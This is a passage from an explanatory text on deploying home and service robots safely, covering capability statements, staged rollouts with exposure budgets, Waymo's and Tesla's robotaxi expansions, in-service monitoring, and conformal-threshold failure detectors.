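A maker can prevent most of these misunderstandings with one page of plain facts. The example below is for the wheeled tidying robot from the 100-home protocol and uses invented results.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Software 3.2, tested January to March 2027. Issued 2 April 2027 |
| Task | Picks up toys, clothes and books under 1 kg from a living-room floor and puts them in a basket |
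| Tested conditions | 2,400 one-hour sessions in 100 homes, each with a living area on one level. A person watched every session, in the room or remotely |
| Not tested | Children under six, stairs, glass, medicines, or use with nobody watching |
| Success rate | Finished alone in 75% of sessions (95% interval: 71% to 79%), finished with help in 7%, did not finish in 18% |
| Human help | Needed in 9% of sessions. A remote operator steered the robot in 5%, and someone in the home freed it in 4% |
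| Injuries | None in 2,400 hours. This does not rule out a rate of one injury in 800 hours |
| Known failures | Misses clear plastic, catches on fringed rugs, and may put batteries or coins in the toy basket |
| Stop control | Red button on the robot and on the remote. The wheels brake and the arm holds still, but the gripper keeps its grip |
| Data recorded | Video of every session. The maker keeps the half-minute before and after a near miss, which its safety staff may watch, and deletes the rest within a week |

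The interval assumes a correlation of 0.2 between sessions in the same home, so the 2,400 sessions count as about 430 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would give a range of 73% to 77% and make the result look about twice as precise as it is.

Separating out human help matters even more. A maker that counts every session in which the floor ended up clear could truthfully advertise an 82% success rate, but a buyer who lives alone and declines remote operators would get closer to 75%. The average also hides differences between homes, so the maker should add what the worst homes had in common. If the robot finished fewer than half its sessions in ten homes, and most of those had furniture less than 70 centimetres apart, many buyers could measure the gaps between their own furniture to see whether they might have the same problem.

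A marketing department will resist the line on injuries more than any other. At three hours of use a week, 800 hours is about five years, so the line means admitting "we can't rule out one injury every five years". But if the company leaves it out, buyers may take "no injuries" to mean "safe".

### What changes with an update

The rows of the statement that describe hardware, such as the button and the brakes, normally stay valid when the software changes. A new learned policy makes the success rate, the share of human help, the injury record and the known failures out of date. An update can also change what the robot records or its operating limits, for example by letting the robot handle glass.

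The maker should therefore keep the old results on the page under the old version number, and mark the new version as untested until it has its own results. A quick retest of three sessions in each of 100 homes would measure the success rate only to within about six points either way, so a fall from 75% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. The retest should also concentrate on the failures the maker already knows to look for.

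When an update changes how a robot behaves, owners have to be told in a form they will notice, because they have learned the old robot's habits. Someone who has found over three months that it always stops for the cat will have stopped watching. If the new version stops for the cat less reliably, that person's trust is no longer justified. Owners need a list of what the robot may now do differently as well as a list of its new abilities.

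### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The engineering body IEEE has a standard for this kind of openness, IEEE 7001-2021. It covers autonomous systems in general and specifically mentions care robots in assisted living, according to IEEE's description (2022). Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who drafted the standard, wanted transparency that an assessor could measure and test, so that a company could no longer just declare itself transparent (*IEEE P7001*, 2021).

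The draft standard sorts people into five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the standard defines five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. For users, the levels start with a manual and go up through interactive training to a robot that can explain what it has just done, and then to one that can explain what it would do in a given situation. A maker can use the levels to set requirements before building a robot, and an assessor can use them to grade a finished one.

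The specimen statement would serve users at the lower levels but do little for an accident investigator, who needs the robot's logs to trace what happened inside it. The standard also grades how well people can find out about a robot, not how well the robot works. A robot that drops a third of the plates could still score highly on transparency if people can find that out.

### People who will never read the statement

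Visitors and toddlers do not read manuals. A plumber who comes for an hour will judge the robot by its looks, and a human shape suggests human ability. Someone who sees a head and two five-fingered hands will expect the robot to take a hot dish, hold a door against the wind or catch a falling child.

Speech also makes a robot seem more capable. According to 1X's launch announcement, NEO can recognise the ingredients on a kitchen counter and suggest dishes. It can't cook them, but a guest has good reason to assume it can, because a person who talks about food this way can nearly always cook. Abdullahi's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people but is still refining these uses. An older person who needs steadying may reach for the robot's arm before that work is finished.

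The robot's movements can show people some of what it can and cannot do. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* argues that people understand a robot more easily from its body than from spoken explanations, which tend to be long and to interrupt a group. If a robot turns its head towards an item and pauses before reaching for it, everyone nearby has a moment to object. A robot that keeps its hands at its sides when somebody holds out a hot cup makes its limit fairly clear.

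Even good signals fail with someone who is asleep, frightened or too young to understand them. Safety engineers therefore remove hazards by design where they can, put guards around those they can't remove, and use warnings only for the risks that remain. NEO's covered joints protect a child's fingers whether or not anybody has read about them, and its low weight reduces the harm if it falls. A warning not to leave children alone with the robot works only if parents follow it every evening for years, even when they are tired. If a maker knows that parents will sometimes leave the room, it should build the robot to stop when they leave.

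## Widening a deployment in stages

After a pilot in 100 homes, a company can widen the robot's use in several ways besides selling more robots. Each of these changes can expose failures that the pilot could not have revealed. The table gives examples for the tidying robot, whose pilot was in single-level homes without young children.

| What widens | Example of a step | What the step could reveal |
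|---|---|---|
| Places | Homes with stairs | Falls down the steps |
| Hours | Evening sessions | Objects missed in dim light |
| Tasks | Picking up glass as well as toys | Broken glass on the floor |
| Speed and force | 0.5 metres a second instead of 0.3 | Harder collisions, with 2.8 times the energy |
| People | Children under six | Children who grab the arm or sit on the base |
| Autonomy | No remote supervisor | Mistakes the supervisor used to stop |
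| Number of robots | 1,000 homes instead of 100 | Rare faults and queues for remote help |

Adding robots can overload the people who help them remotely, even though it doesn't make any single session more dangerous. If each robot needs three minutes of remote help per hour, 100 robots running at the same time keep five helpers busy, and 10,000 need 500. An internet outage could also leave thousands of robots stuck at once.

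### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the company's next update allows evening sessions, lets the robot pick up glass and raises its top speed. Over the following month, owners report nine broken glasses. The cause could be the dim light, the new task, the speed or any combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations. Undoing the changes one by one to find the cause would take months, and more glasses would break in the meantime.

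The simplest remedy is to make one change per stage. A company that needs to move faster can instead divide the homes into groups. To test evening sessions and glass together, it gives 25 homes evening sessions, 25 glass, and 25 both, and leaves 25 unchanged. If glasses break only in the homes with both, the robot probably can't see glass well in dim light. Each group has only a quarter of the exposure, though, so this method finds common failures but not rare injuries.

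Some changes always come together, as when a move to a new city changes the streets, weather and local habits at once. The company can compensate by temporarily tightening another limit. For example, when it first accepts homes with toddlers, it could halve the robot's speed and keep an attendant in the room, even if its other customers no longer need one.

### How much exposure to add

Suppose the tidying robot has run for 36,000 hours in 100 homes, with no injuries and no interventions that prevented one. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its injury rate is 3/T, where *T* is the exposure so far. If the next stage adds *E* hours, the number of harmful events to expect in it could be as high as

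3E/T.

The company might set a limit of three such events before the next review. Then 3*E*/*T* can be at most 3, so *E* can be at most *T*, which means each stage may add no more exposure than the robot has had in its whole history. This example shows how to tie the size of a stage to the evidence, and is not an industry rule.

Going straight to 10,000 homes would exceed the budget on the first day. At four hours a day each, those homes would add 40,000 hours daily, and the company could not rule out an average of about 3.3 injuries a day (3 × 40,000 / 36,000).

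With 90-day stages and no injuries, the budget gives this schedule:

| Stage | Homes | Hours added | Upper bound on the injury rate at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pilot) | 100 | 36,000 | None yet |
| 2 | 100 | 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 hours |
| 3 | 200 | 72,000 | 1 in 24,000 hours |
| 4 | 400 | 144,000 | 1 in 48,000 hours |
| 6 | 1,600 | 576,000 | 1 in 192,000 hours |
| 8 | 6,400 | 2,304,000 | 1 in 768,000 hours |
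| 9 | 10,000 | 3,600,000 | 1 in 1,536,000 hours |

The company reaches 10,000 homes after about two years. One injury would slow the rollout by raising the bound to about 4.7/T. Even after the engineers have dealt with the cause, the next stage may add only 63% of the exposure accumulated so far.

The three events are a worst-case average, not an agreed number of acceptable injuries. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, a full-sized stage would have a 35% chance of four or more events. A budget that is tolerable for bruises is far too high for burns or broken bones. Cutting it to 0.3 events would limit each stage to a tenth of the exposure so far, making the rollout too slow to be practical. For severe injuries the company therefore needs other evidence, such as measurements showing that the arm cannot press hard enough to break a bone.

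None of the exposure so far involved toddlers, so the company would need to run a small separate trial before it could use the formula for homes with toddlers.

### Waymo's sequence

Waymo widened its robotaxi service mostly by changing one thing at a time, either who rode in the cars or whether anyone sat at the wheel. In San Francisco, it began with trained specialists at the wheel and in 2021 let invited members of the public ride with them. In 2022, employees began riding with nobody at the wheel, and invited testers followed later that year. Waymo opened the service to everyone in June 2024.

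The company followed a similar sequence for freeways. Employees began taking driverless freeway rides around Phoenix in January 2024, when paying passengers were already riding on the city's streets. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

Starting with employees protects passengers who know less about the risks, but not other drivers on the freeway, who encounter the same car whoever is riding in it. The employee stage lasted nearly two years but did not prevent the construction-zone incidents of November 2026.

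Other companies begin with different limits. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes rides on three services in San Francisco in 2026. Zoox offered newcomers driverless rides from one storefront to about a dozen destinations, while Tesla covered most of the Bay Area but kept a safety driver in every car. Nearly all the rides were flawless, but the article treats this as weak evidence because Zoox may have picked easy routes and Tesla's driver could step in. Zoox still has to show that its cars can handle the rest of the city, and Tesla still has to show that its cars can do so without a safety driver.

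### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes what the company checks before it approves a release. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows some residual risk to remain. Waymo applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy*.

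The twelve criteria fall roughly into three groups: sound engineering, predicted driving, and the handling of faults. Most have a household equivalent.

| Group | Waymo's criterion | Equivalent for a tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | The hazard analysis, with a remedy for each serious hazard |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | Keeping outsiders from steering the robot or using its cameras |
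| Engineering | Verification and validation | A passed test for every written requirement |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Tests in which someone suddenly steps into the robot's path |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Predicted injuries per hour, but with no human rate to compare |
| Driving | Impeded progress | Time spent blocking a doorway or waiting for rescue |
| Driving | Rules of the road compliance | Only a loose one, such as staying out of closed-off rooms |
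| Driving | Vulnerable road users interactions | Behaviour near toddlers, frail people and pets |
| Driving | High severity assessment | A search for the worst cases, such as a fall down the stairs |
| Faults | Conservative severity estimates | Rating each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Faults | Risk management | Tracking every unresolved risk against a deadline |
| Faults | Field safety | Watching robots in service, with the power to suspend them |

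*Collision avoidance testing* covers conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver who pulls out in front of the car. Waymo compares the car's predicted response with that of a reference model. One such model represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, which is a stricter standard than the average human driver. A scenario counts in the car's favor if the car would avoid the collision or make it less severe than the reference driver would, and against it otherwise. Each group of related scenarios has its own pass mark, so a car can do worse than the reference driver in some scenarios and still pass.

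*Predicted collision risk* is an estimate of how many collisions the new release will have per million miles at each level of severity. Waymo calculates it from real and simulated collisions and compares it with an adjusted collision rate for human drivers. The reviewers also consider how certain the difference is, whether the release is worse than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter. The planned size of the deployment matters too, because at a constant rate the expected number of collisions grows in proportion to the miles driven.

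*Impeded progress* covers a car that stops where it shouldn't, drives too slowly, or gets stranded and needs someone to fetch it. Waymo compares the frequency and length of these events with target rates. It pays particular attention to stops near high-speed roads, delays to other vehicles, and collisions that a stopped car may contribute to. This criterion matters for any robot that responds to uncertainty by stopping. For example, a delivery robot that waits in a kerb ramp would do well on a collision count but badly on this criterion.

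Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets for any criterion. They say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. Some of Waymo's other papers explain how it sets particular targets, but without the full set of targets, an outsider can see what Waymo examines and not how good a result has to be. Two companies could both report meeting all twelve criteria while accepting very different levels of risk.

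### Who approves a release

Three levels of Waymo staff take part in a decision. Each assessment method has an owner, who suggests targets and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before each round of evaluation and makes the final decision.

The board decides whether to deploy the release and how. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog from the permitted operating conditions, introduce the software gradually across the fleet, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than another. Like the exposure limit in the home example, the mileage cap restricts how much harm an unnoticed fault could do before the next decision.

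No fixed formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past. Judgment is probably unavoidable when the evidence ranges from crash predictions to unfinished paperwork. But it leaves room for commercial pressure, and everyone in the process works for Waymo. A separate team writes the *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Both are independent of the staff who run the tests.

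Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He also claims in the filing that Figure 02, the model used at BMW, produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

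Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. According to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods. The current status of the case is unclear, and no ruling or settlement is widely known.

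The allegations are unproven, and the significance of the force claim depends on where the robot works. BMW kept people outside barriers while Figure 02 worked, and the robot needed to be strong to lift metal parts. The same strength would matter far more in a kitchen, so a company moving from factories to homes needs someone who can block the move until the force is low enough.

A safety head is not independent if the executive who wants to launch can dismiss them for refusing approval. Their approval also means less, because outsiders can't tell whether they felt free to refuse. A robot maker could have its safety head report to the board, require the board's consent to dismiss them, and record every objection that executives overrule. Giving an outside reviewer access to that record would provide a stronger check.

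### Software updates as new releases

A company that has expanded its service carefully can undo much of that work by sending a new learned policy to every robot at once. It should treat the update as a new release and roll it out in stages too.

Engineers can begin by running the new policy in *shadow mode*. Both policies receive the robot's sensor data, but only the old one controls its movements, and the engineers compare the actions each one chooses. If the new policy would have closed the gripper on a child's hand, they find out without anyone being hurt. Shadow mode is much less informative about what would have happened next. If the new policy would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what the robot would have seen after turning left or how a person might have reacted.

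The company can then release the update to a small share of its fleet. If 10,000 robots each run four hours a day, a 1% release provides 400 hours of exposure daily. A fault that appears once in 1,000 hours has a 95% chance of showing up within 3,000 hours, or about a week. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours, the same 100 robots would need about two years to reach that chance. A small release can therefore catch common faults, but the company will find the rare ones only after most customers have the update. The first 100 homes should also include a mix of layouts and households, not only enthusiasts who volunteer for early software.

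When a fault appears, the company needs a *rollback*, a return to the previous version of the software. The old version must still work with the robot's current maps, settings and hardware. The robot must also be able to finish or safely abandon its task before it restarts, for example by putting down a glass it is holding. Rolling back can also reopen a security hole that the update had closed, so engineers should keep security fixes separate from new behaviour where they can.

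Whether evidence from the old version still counts depends on what changed. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo combines tests of the new configuration with data from earlier releases that remain relevant to its behaviour, and the size of the change determines how much it relies on the older data. If the tidying robot's engineers gave the old 36,000 hours half weight, the upper bound on the injury rate would rise from one in 12,000 hours to one in 6,000, but there is no accepted method for choosing the weight.

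Discarding all the old evidence with each new policy would greatly slow deployment. Suppose each policy starts with only 300 hours of testing in mock homes, and the company doubles its exposure at weekly reviews. The update would take ten weeks to reach the whole fleet of 10,000 robots, so a company that retrains its robots every month would replace each policy before the whole fleet could run it. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to say that old evidence still applies, and a reviewer should ask them to show why.

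### Tesla's rollout in Austin

Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with invited riders and about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor aboard. By mid-January 2026 the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, with 14 reported crashes, which Fortune (2026) calculated as about one per 57,000 miles. Tesla says it began driving without onboard staff on 22 January. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* on 20 August that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

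Tesla began offering unsupervised rides in Dallas in April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In September it introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. It also extended Austin's hours to midnight, began running its Model Y robotaxis in Dallas around the clock on 11 November, and opened Cybercab rides there on 19 November. Because the city, vehicle, hours and fleet size all changed within about eleven weeks, a citywide crash rate could not separate their effects. Tesla's engineers would need detailed internal data to do that.

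The exposure also grew quickly. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July, and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the next milestone on 3 September. By 18 October the total was 3.1 million. Under the three-event budget from the home example, that growth would have required reviews at roughly 760,000, 1.5 million and 3 million miles. Tesla may have held them, but its mileage announcements don't show what results would have stopped the expansion.

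Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes Tesla's safety report on 3.1 million driverless miles. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had only about a one in 9,000 chance of having no injury collisions. The result for pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker evidence, because Tesla estimated only 0.52 such collisions for human drivers, which would give them a 59% chance of having none.

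The injury comparison also depends on the counting rules. Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the crash went to hospital. That rule is reasonable if the human estimate uses it too. The human estimate should also cover similar roads, since Tesla's driverless rides mostly take place at low speeds and off the highway, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). In 43 crash reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour.

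Recent counts can also change as companies revise their reports. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that Tesla first described a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage, then added minor injuries and a hospitalisation in December. A company that holds a stage-gate review the week after a stage ends may therefore have an incomplete record.

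After Tesla took the monitors out of its cars, remote operators could still help a car or take control of it. Tesla's crash count includes cases in which they did, so it partly reflects their performance. But a remote operator depends on the network and has a narrower view than someone in the car. The Cybercab removes another protection because it has no steering wheel. If something goes wrong with a Model Y, Tesla can put a driver back in it, as Waymo did on freeways, but it can't do that with a Cybercab. It makes sense to take a step like that later than the others, and with fewer vehicles at first.

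Tesla had 45 Cybercabs authorised for commercial use in Texas when it launched the car in September. By 17 November it had registered 773, including 200 that day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers, so this overstates how fast the service grew. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in total, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving. If it did, the total cannot be compared with the 3.1 million.

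### The cost of waiting

Slow expansion can also lead to more deaths if the robot is safer than what it replaces. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made this argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures and compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of these futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

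Waymo's cars currently drive about 50 million miles a quarter and have roughly 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Delaying a doubling of that mileage by three months would therefore mean about 155 more injury crashes. This estimate assumes that the new trips replace human driving mile for mile and that the cars are as safe in new places as in the old ones.

The argument for early release also assumes that the company knows its car is safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence would take roughly 25 billion miles, even if the observed rate were exactly 10% below the human rate. For injury crashes, which are far more common, it would take about 72 million miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to show, so Waymo can make this argument about injuries on city streets much more convincingly than a newcomer can.

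People who favour slower expansion assume that serious faults remain, that a smaller fleet would be enough to expose them, and that the company would use the extra time to look for them. Robots running the same software have the same software faults, so one bad update can endanger people in every city at once. A single bad crash can also set a company back by years, as it did for the robotaxi firm Cruise. But waiting helps only if the smaller fleet keeps running, including in places such as construction zones, and somebody studies the results.

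The case for releasing a tidying robot quickly is weak. A six-month delay would leave some toys on the floor and perhaps cause a few trips, while a hasty release could put robots with dangerous arms in thousands of homes. A robot that steadied frail people as they got out of bed might be worth releasing sooner, but its maker would first have to show that people who used it fell less often.

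## Monitoring robots in service

When a company stops sending attendants to watch its robots, it learns about failures only from the robots' records and from people who complain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety engineering for robots, warns that a well-supported safety claim can stop being true in service as the hardware, the software and people's behaviour change. The company therefore has to keep checking the claim.

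### From the robot to the reviewer

Suppose the tidying robot from the 100-home protocol is now in 1,000 homes. In one of them, it reaches for a toy car just as a seven-year-old grabs it, and the gripper closes two centimetres from the child's fingers. The child lets go, and the robot tries again, puts the car in the basket and logs a completed task.

To find a near miss, the company needs a detailed log. The robot should record its sensor measurements, the movement the learned policy commanded, and the movement the motors made, along with the time and software version for each entry. If the policy commanded a stop but the arm kept moving, engineers should check the motors and brakes before retraining the policy.

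The robot can easily mark some events automatically. A jump in motor current suggests that the arm has touched something, and the software can count stops and retries. A tilt sensor can show that someone picked the robot up and moved it, which is an intervention even if nobody reports it. User reports arrive separately, through an app or a phone number printed on the robot for visitors. Staff then have to match them with the logs, which is hard when a parent writes only that the robot "nearly got her hand on Tuesday".

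Staff should then triage the events, ranking them for review by the worst harm that could plausibly have followed. The near miss with the toy car should reach a reviewer the same day, while a robot stuck on a rug can wait for the weekly count. The reviewer watches the clip, classifies the event and looks for similar ones in other homes. For serious events, the reviewer also needs the authority to suspend a task across the fleet.

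A robot that falls downstairs may break its transmitter and send nothing. If the company counts only the logs it receives, it could miss its worst accidents, so someone should phone the household when a robot goes silent during a task.

### Near misses and unsafe successes

Serious injuries are too rare to give an early warning. If 1,000 robots each run four hours a day, they accumulate 120,000 hours in 30 days. At one injury per 100,000 hours, they would cause about one injury a month on average. If an update doubled that rate, the average would rise to about two, but two injuries in a month could easily be chance. If near misses happen once every 500 hours, however, there are about 240 a month, and a doubling would be obvious within a week.

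Near misses are a useful warning only for injuries with the same causes. Fewer near misses with a robot's gripper would not make a battery fire less likely. An update that makes the gripper squeeze harder could also make injuries worse without changing the number of near misses.

The company should also look for *unsafe successes*, in which the robot finishes its task in a dangerous way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a completion rate counts these together with safe successes. They matter especially in long tasks. An early error in such a task can stay hidden until the robot later touches something, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026). For example, a robot might lift a glass with a poor grip and carry it across the room 50 times, then drop it on the 51st. The first 50 runs count as successes, although the grip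 was poor in each.

Each count needs its own unit of exposure:

| Event | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The gripper closes beside a hand | Per hour with a person within reach |
| Unsafe success | The floor ends up clear, but the robot reversed towards someone kneeling | Per completed task |
| Contact | The base bumps a shin | Per hour with a person in the room |
| Stop | The robot freezes in a doorway | Per hour of running |
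| Retry | The robot needs a third attempt to grasp a cup | Per object |
| Intervention | The owner lifts the robot off a rug | Per task |
| User report | A visitor says the robot frightened her | Per 1,000 homes per month |

If near misses are measured in the wrong unit, their rate can fall even as the robot becomes more dangerous to be near. Suppose near misses fall from one in 500 running hours to one in 1,000 after an update. Over the same period, families grow used to the robot, and the share of running time with a person within reach drops from 60% to 20%. The rate has then risen from one near miss in 300 hours near a person to one in 200.

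### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, calls for companies to monitor *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator links a measure and its threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measure crosses the threshold, the claim may no longer hold. A monthly count of near misses becomes an indicator only when the company has decided how many would contradict a claim in its safety case.

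The tidying robot could have these three:

| Assumption in the safety case | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within 10 cm | It takes longer than 10 cm in a daily self-test | Suspend that robot. If 1% of the fleet fails in a week, halve every robot's speed and inspect the brakes |
| Children under six are rarely in the room | The robot detects someone under 115 cm tall in more than 1 in 200 sessions | Make the robot stop whenever it detects a small child, and run a separate trial with young children |
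| The gripper rarely closes near a hand | It closes within 5 cm of a hand more than once per 1,000 hours with a person within reach | Stop picking things up within a metre of anyone until engineers find the cause |

All three can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The second is especially useful because a robot that works exactly as intended might still cross the threshold if the engineers were wrong to rely on parents to keep young children out.

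The company has to allow for chance when it applies the third threshold. If the true rate were one event per 1,000 hours, about 2% of 1,000-hour periods would still have four or more. The company could act immediately if there are four or more events, and wait for the next 1,000 hours if there are two or three, unless the clips show something alarming.

A humanoid needs a further indicator because it cannot always stop safely. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes PRISM, a monitor that the university's researchers developed with Siemens. Their humanoid's fallback is to stand still with its arms at its sides, but this can be risky on a slippery floor, among people or while it is holding something. The researchers used simulations to work out when the fallback is safe, and PRISM warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely.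 A maker could track the share of time its humanoids spend in such situations and compare it with the share assumed in its safety case.

### Automatic failure detectors

If each of the 1,000 robots does 50 tasks a day, nobody can watch all 50,000 tasks. Researchers have therefore built detectors that calculate a failure score while the robot works and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Much of this work concerns *vision-language-action models*, learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

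*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector that reads the policy's internal features, the numbers the policy computes while choosing a movement. The researchers trained a small network on these features from both successful and failed runs. They tested it on a Franka robot arm with 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They held back three tasks at a time to test the detector on tasks it had not been trained on.

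The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 50%. The detector reached about 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. It also raised more false alarms than its target allowed on three of five benchmarks. Home robots meet new objects and rooms all the time, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well such a detector would work in a home.

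Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a failure detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successes. It treats unfamiliar situations as signs of failure, which avoids having to collect examples of everything that could go wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the results of the best-performing detection score in each test, while a company would have to choose one score in advance.

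FAIL-Detect performed much worse when the setting changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cloth with a green one. Some versions then flagged nearly every successful run as a failure when they used thresholds from the original setting. Thresholds from successful runs in the new setting worked better. The researchers suggest that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

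Two newer detectors deal with parts of this problem. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train the detector and set its threshold. Their detector outperformed SAFE's method with both policies tested on a real arm. With one policy, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. F1 doesn't count the successful runs that correctly raise no alarm, so it is a poor guide to whether a household would tolerate the alarms.

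*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the strongest recent work. The researchers used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones, and trained their detector on the moments before a failure rather than on what a failed run looks like afterwards. They set the threshold to limit both missed failures and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the repeats in which the method had certified a threshold, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but in some settings the limit still failed more often than it held. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help staff sort alarms.

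Detection speed alone is a misleading measure, because a detector that flags every run at the first step would be the fastest but useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore compared speed only among detectors that caught at least 40% of failed runs and left at least 40% of successful runs unflagged.

All these results come from simulators and research robots, not from robots in occupied homes. The detectors are also designed to flag failed tasks rather than dangerous movements. If a robot swings its arm past someone's face and then puts the toy in the basket, the run would count as a success under the researchers' labels. A detector trained on many such runs could learn to treat the swing as normal. A home robot therefore needs separate checks on its distance from people, its speed and its force.

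### How a conformal threshold works

Most of these detectors set their threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses past successes to limit false alarms. In its simplest form, engineers collect *n* successful runs and note the highest failure score in each. They rank these scores from lowest to highest and choose the share *a* of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm. The threshold is the score with rank

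⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With *n* = 99 and *a* = 0.05, this is 100 × 0.95, or the 95th score.

If a new successful run is comparable with the first 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th-lowest of the first 99 scores only if it lands in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Engineers don't need to know how the detector calculates its scores.

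Thresholds set from small samples are crude. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task with *a* = 0.05, which makes the threshold the highest of the 19 scores. One unusual run could raise it substantially and cause failures to be missed. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small-sample correction and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

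In a fleet doing 50,000 tasks a day, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean 2,500 false alarms daily. At two minutes each, checking them would take 83 hours, the daily work of more than ten full-time reviewers. *Foresight* (2026) used a level of 10% in its tests on a real robot, which would double these figures.

Most alarms would also be false. Suppose 2% of the 50,000 tasks fail and the detector catches 80% of those failures. It would raise 800 correct alarms and about 2,450 false ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The company could raise the threshold, but with 99 successful runs the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is 1%, or about 500 false alarms a day. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would require 999 successful runs, and the higher threshold would miss more failures.

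The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. With any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1.7% to 10%. The whole fleet uses the same threshold, so an unlucky set could produce 5,000 false alarms every day.

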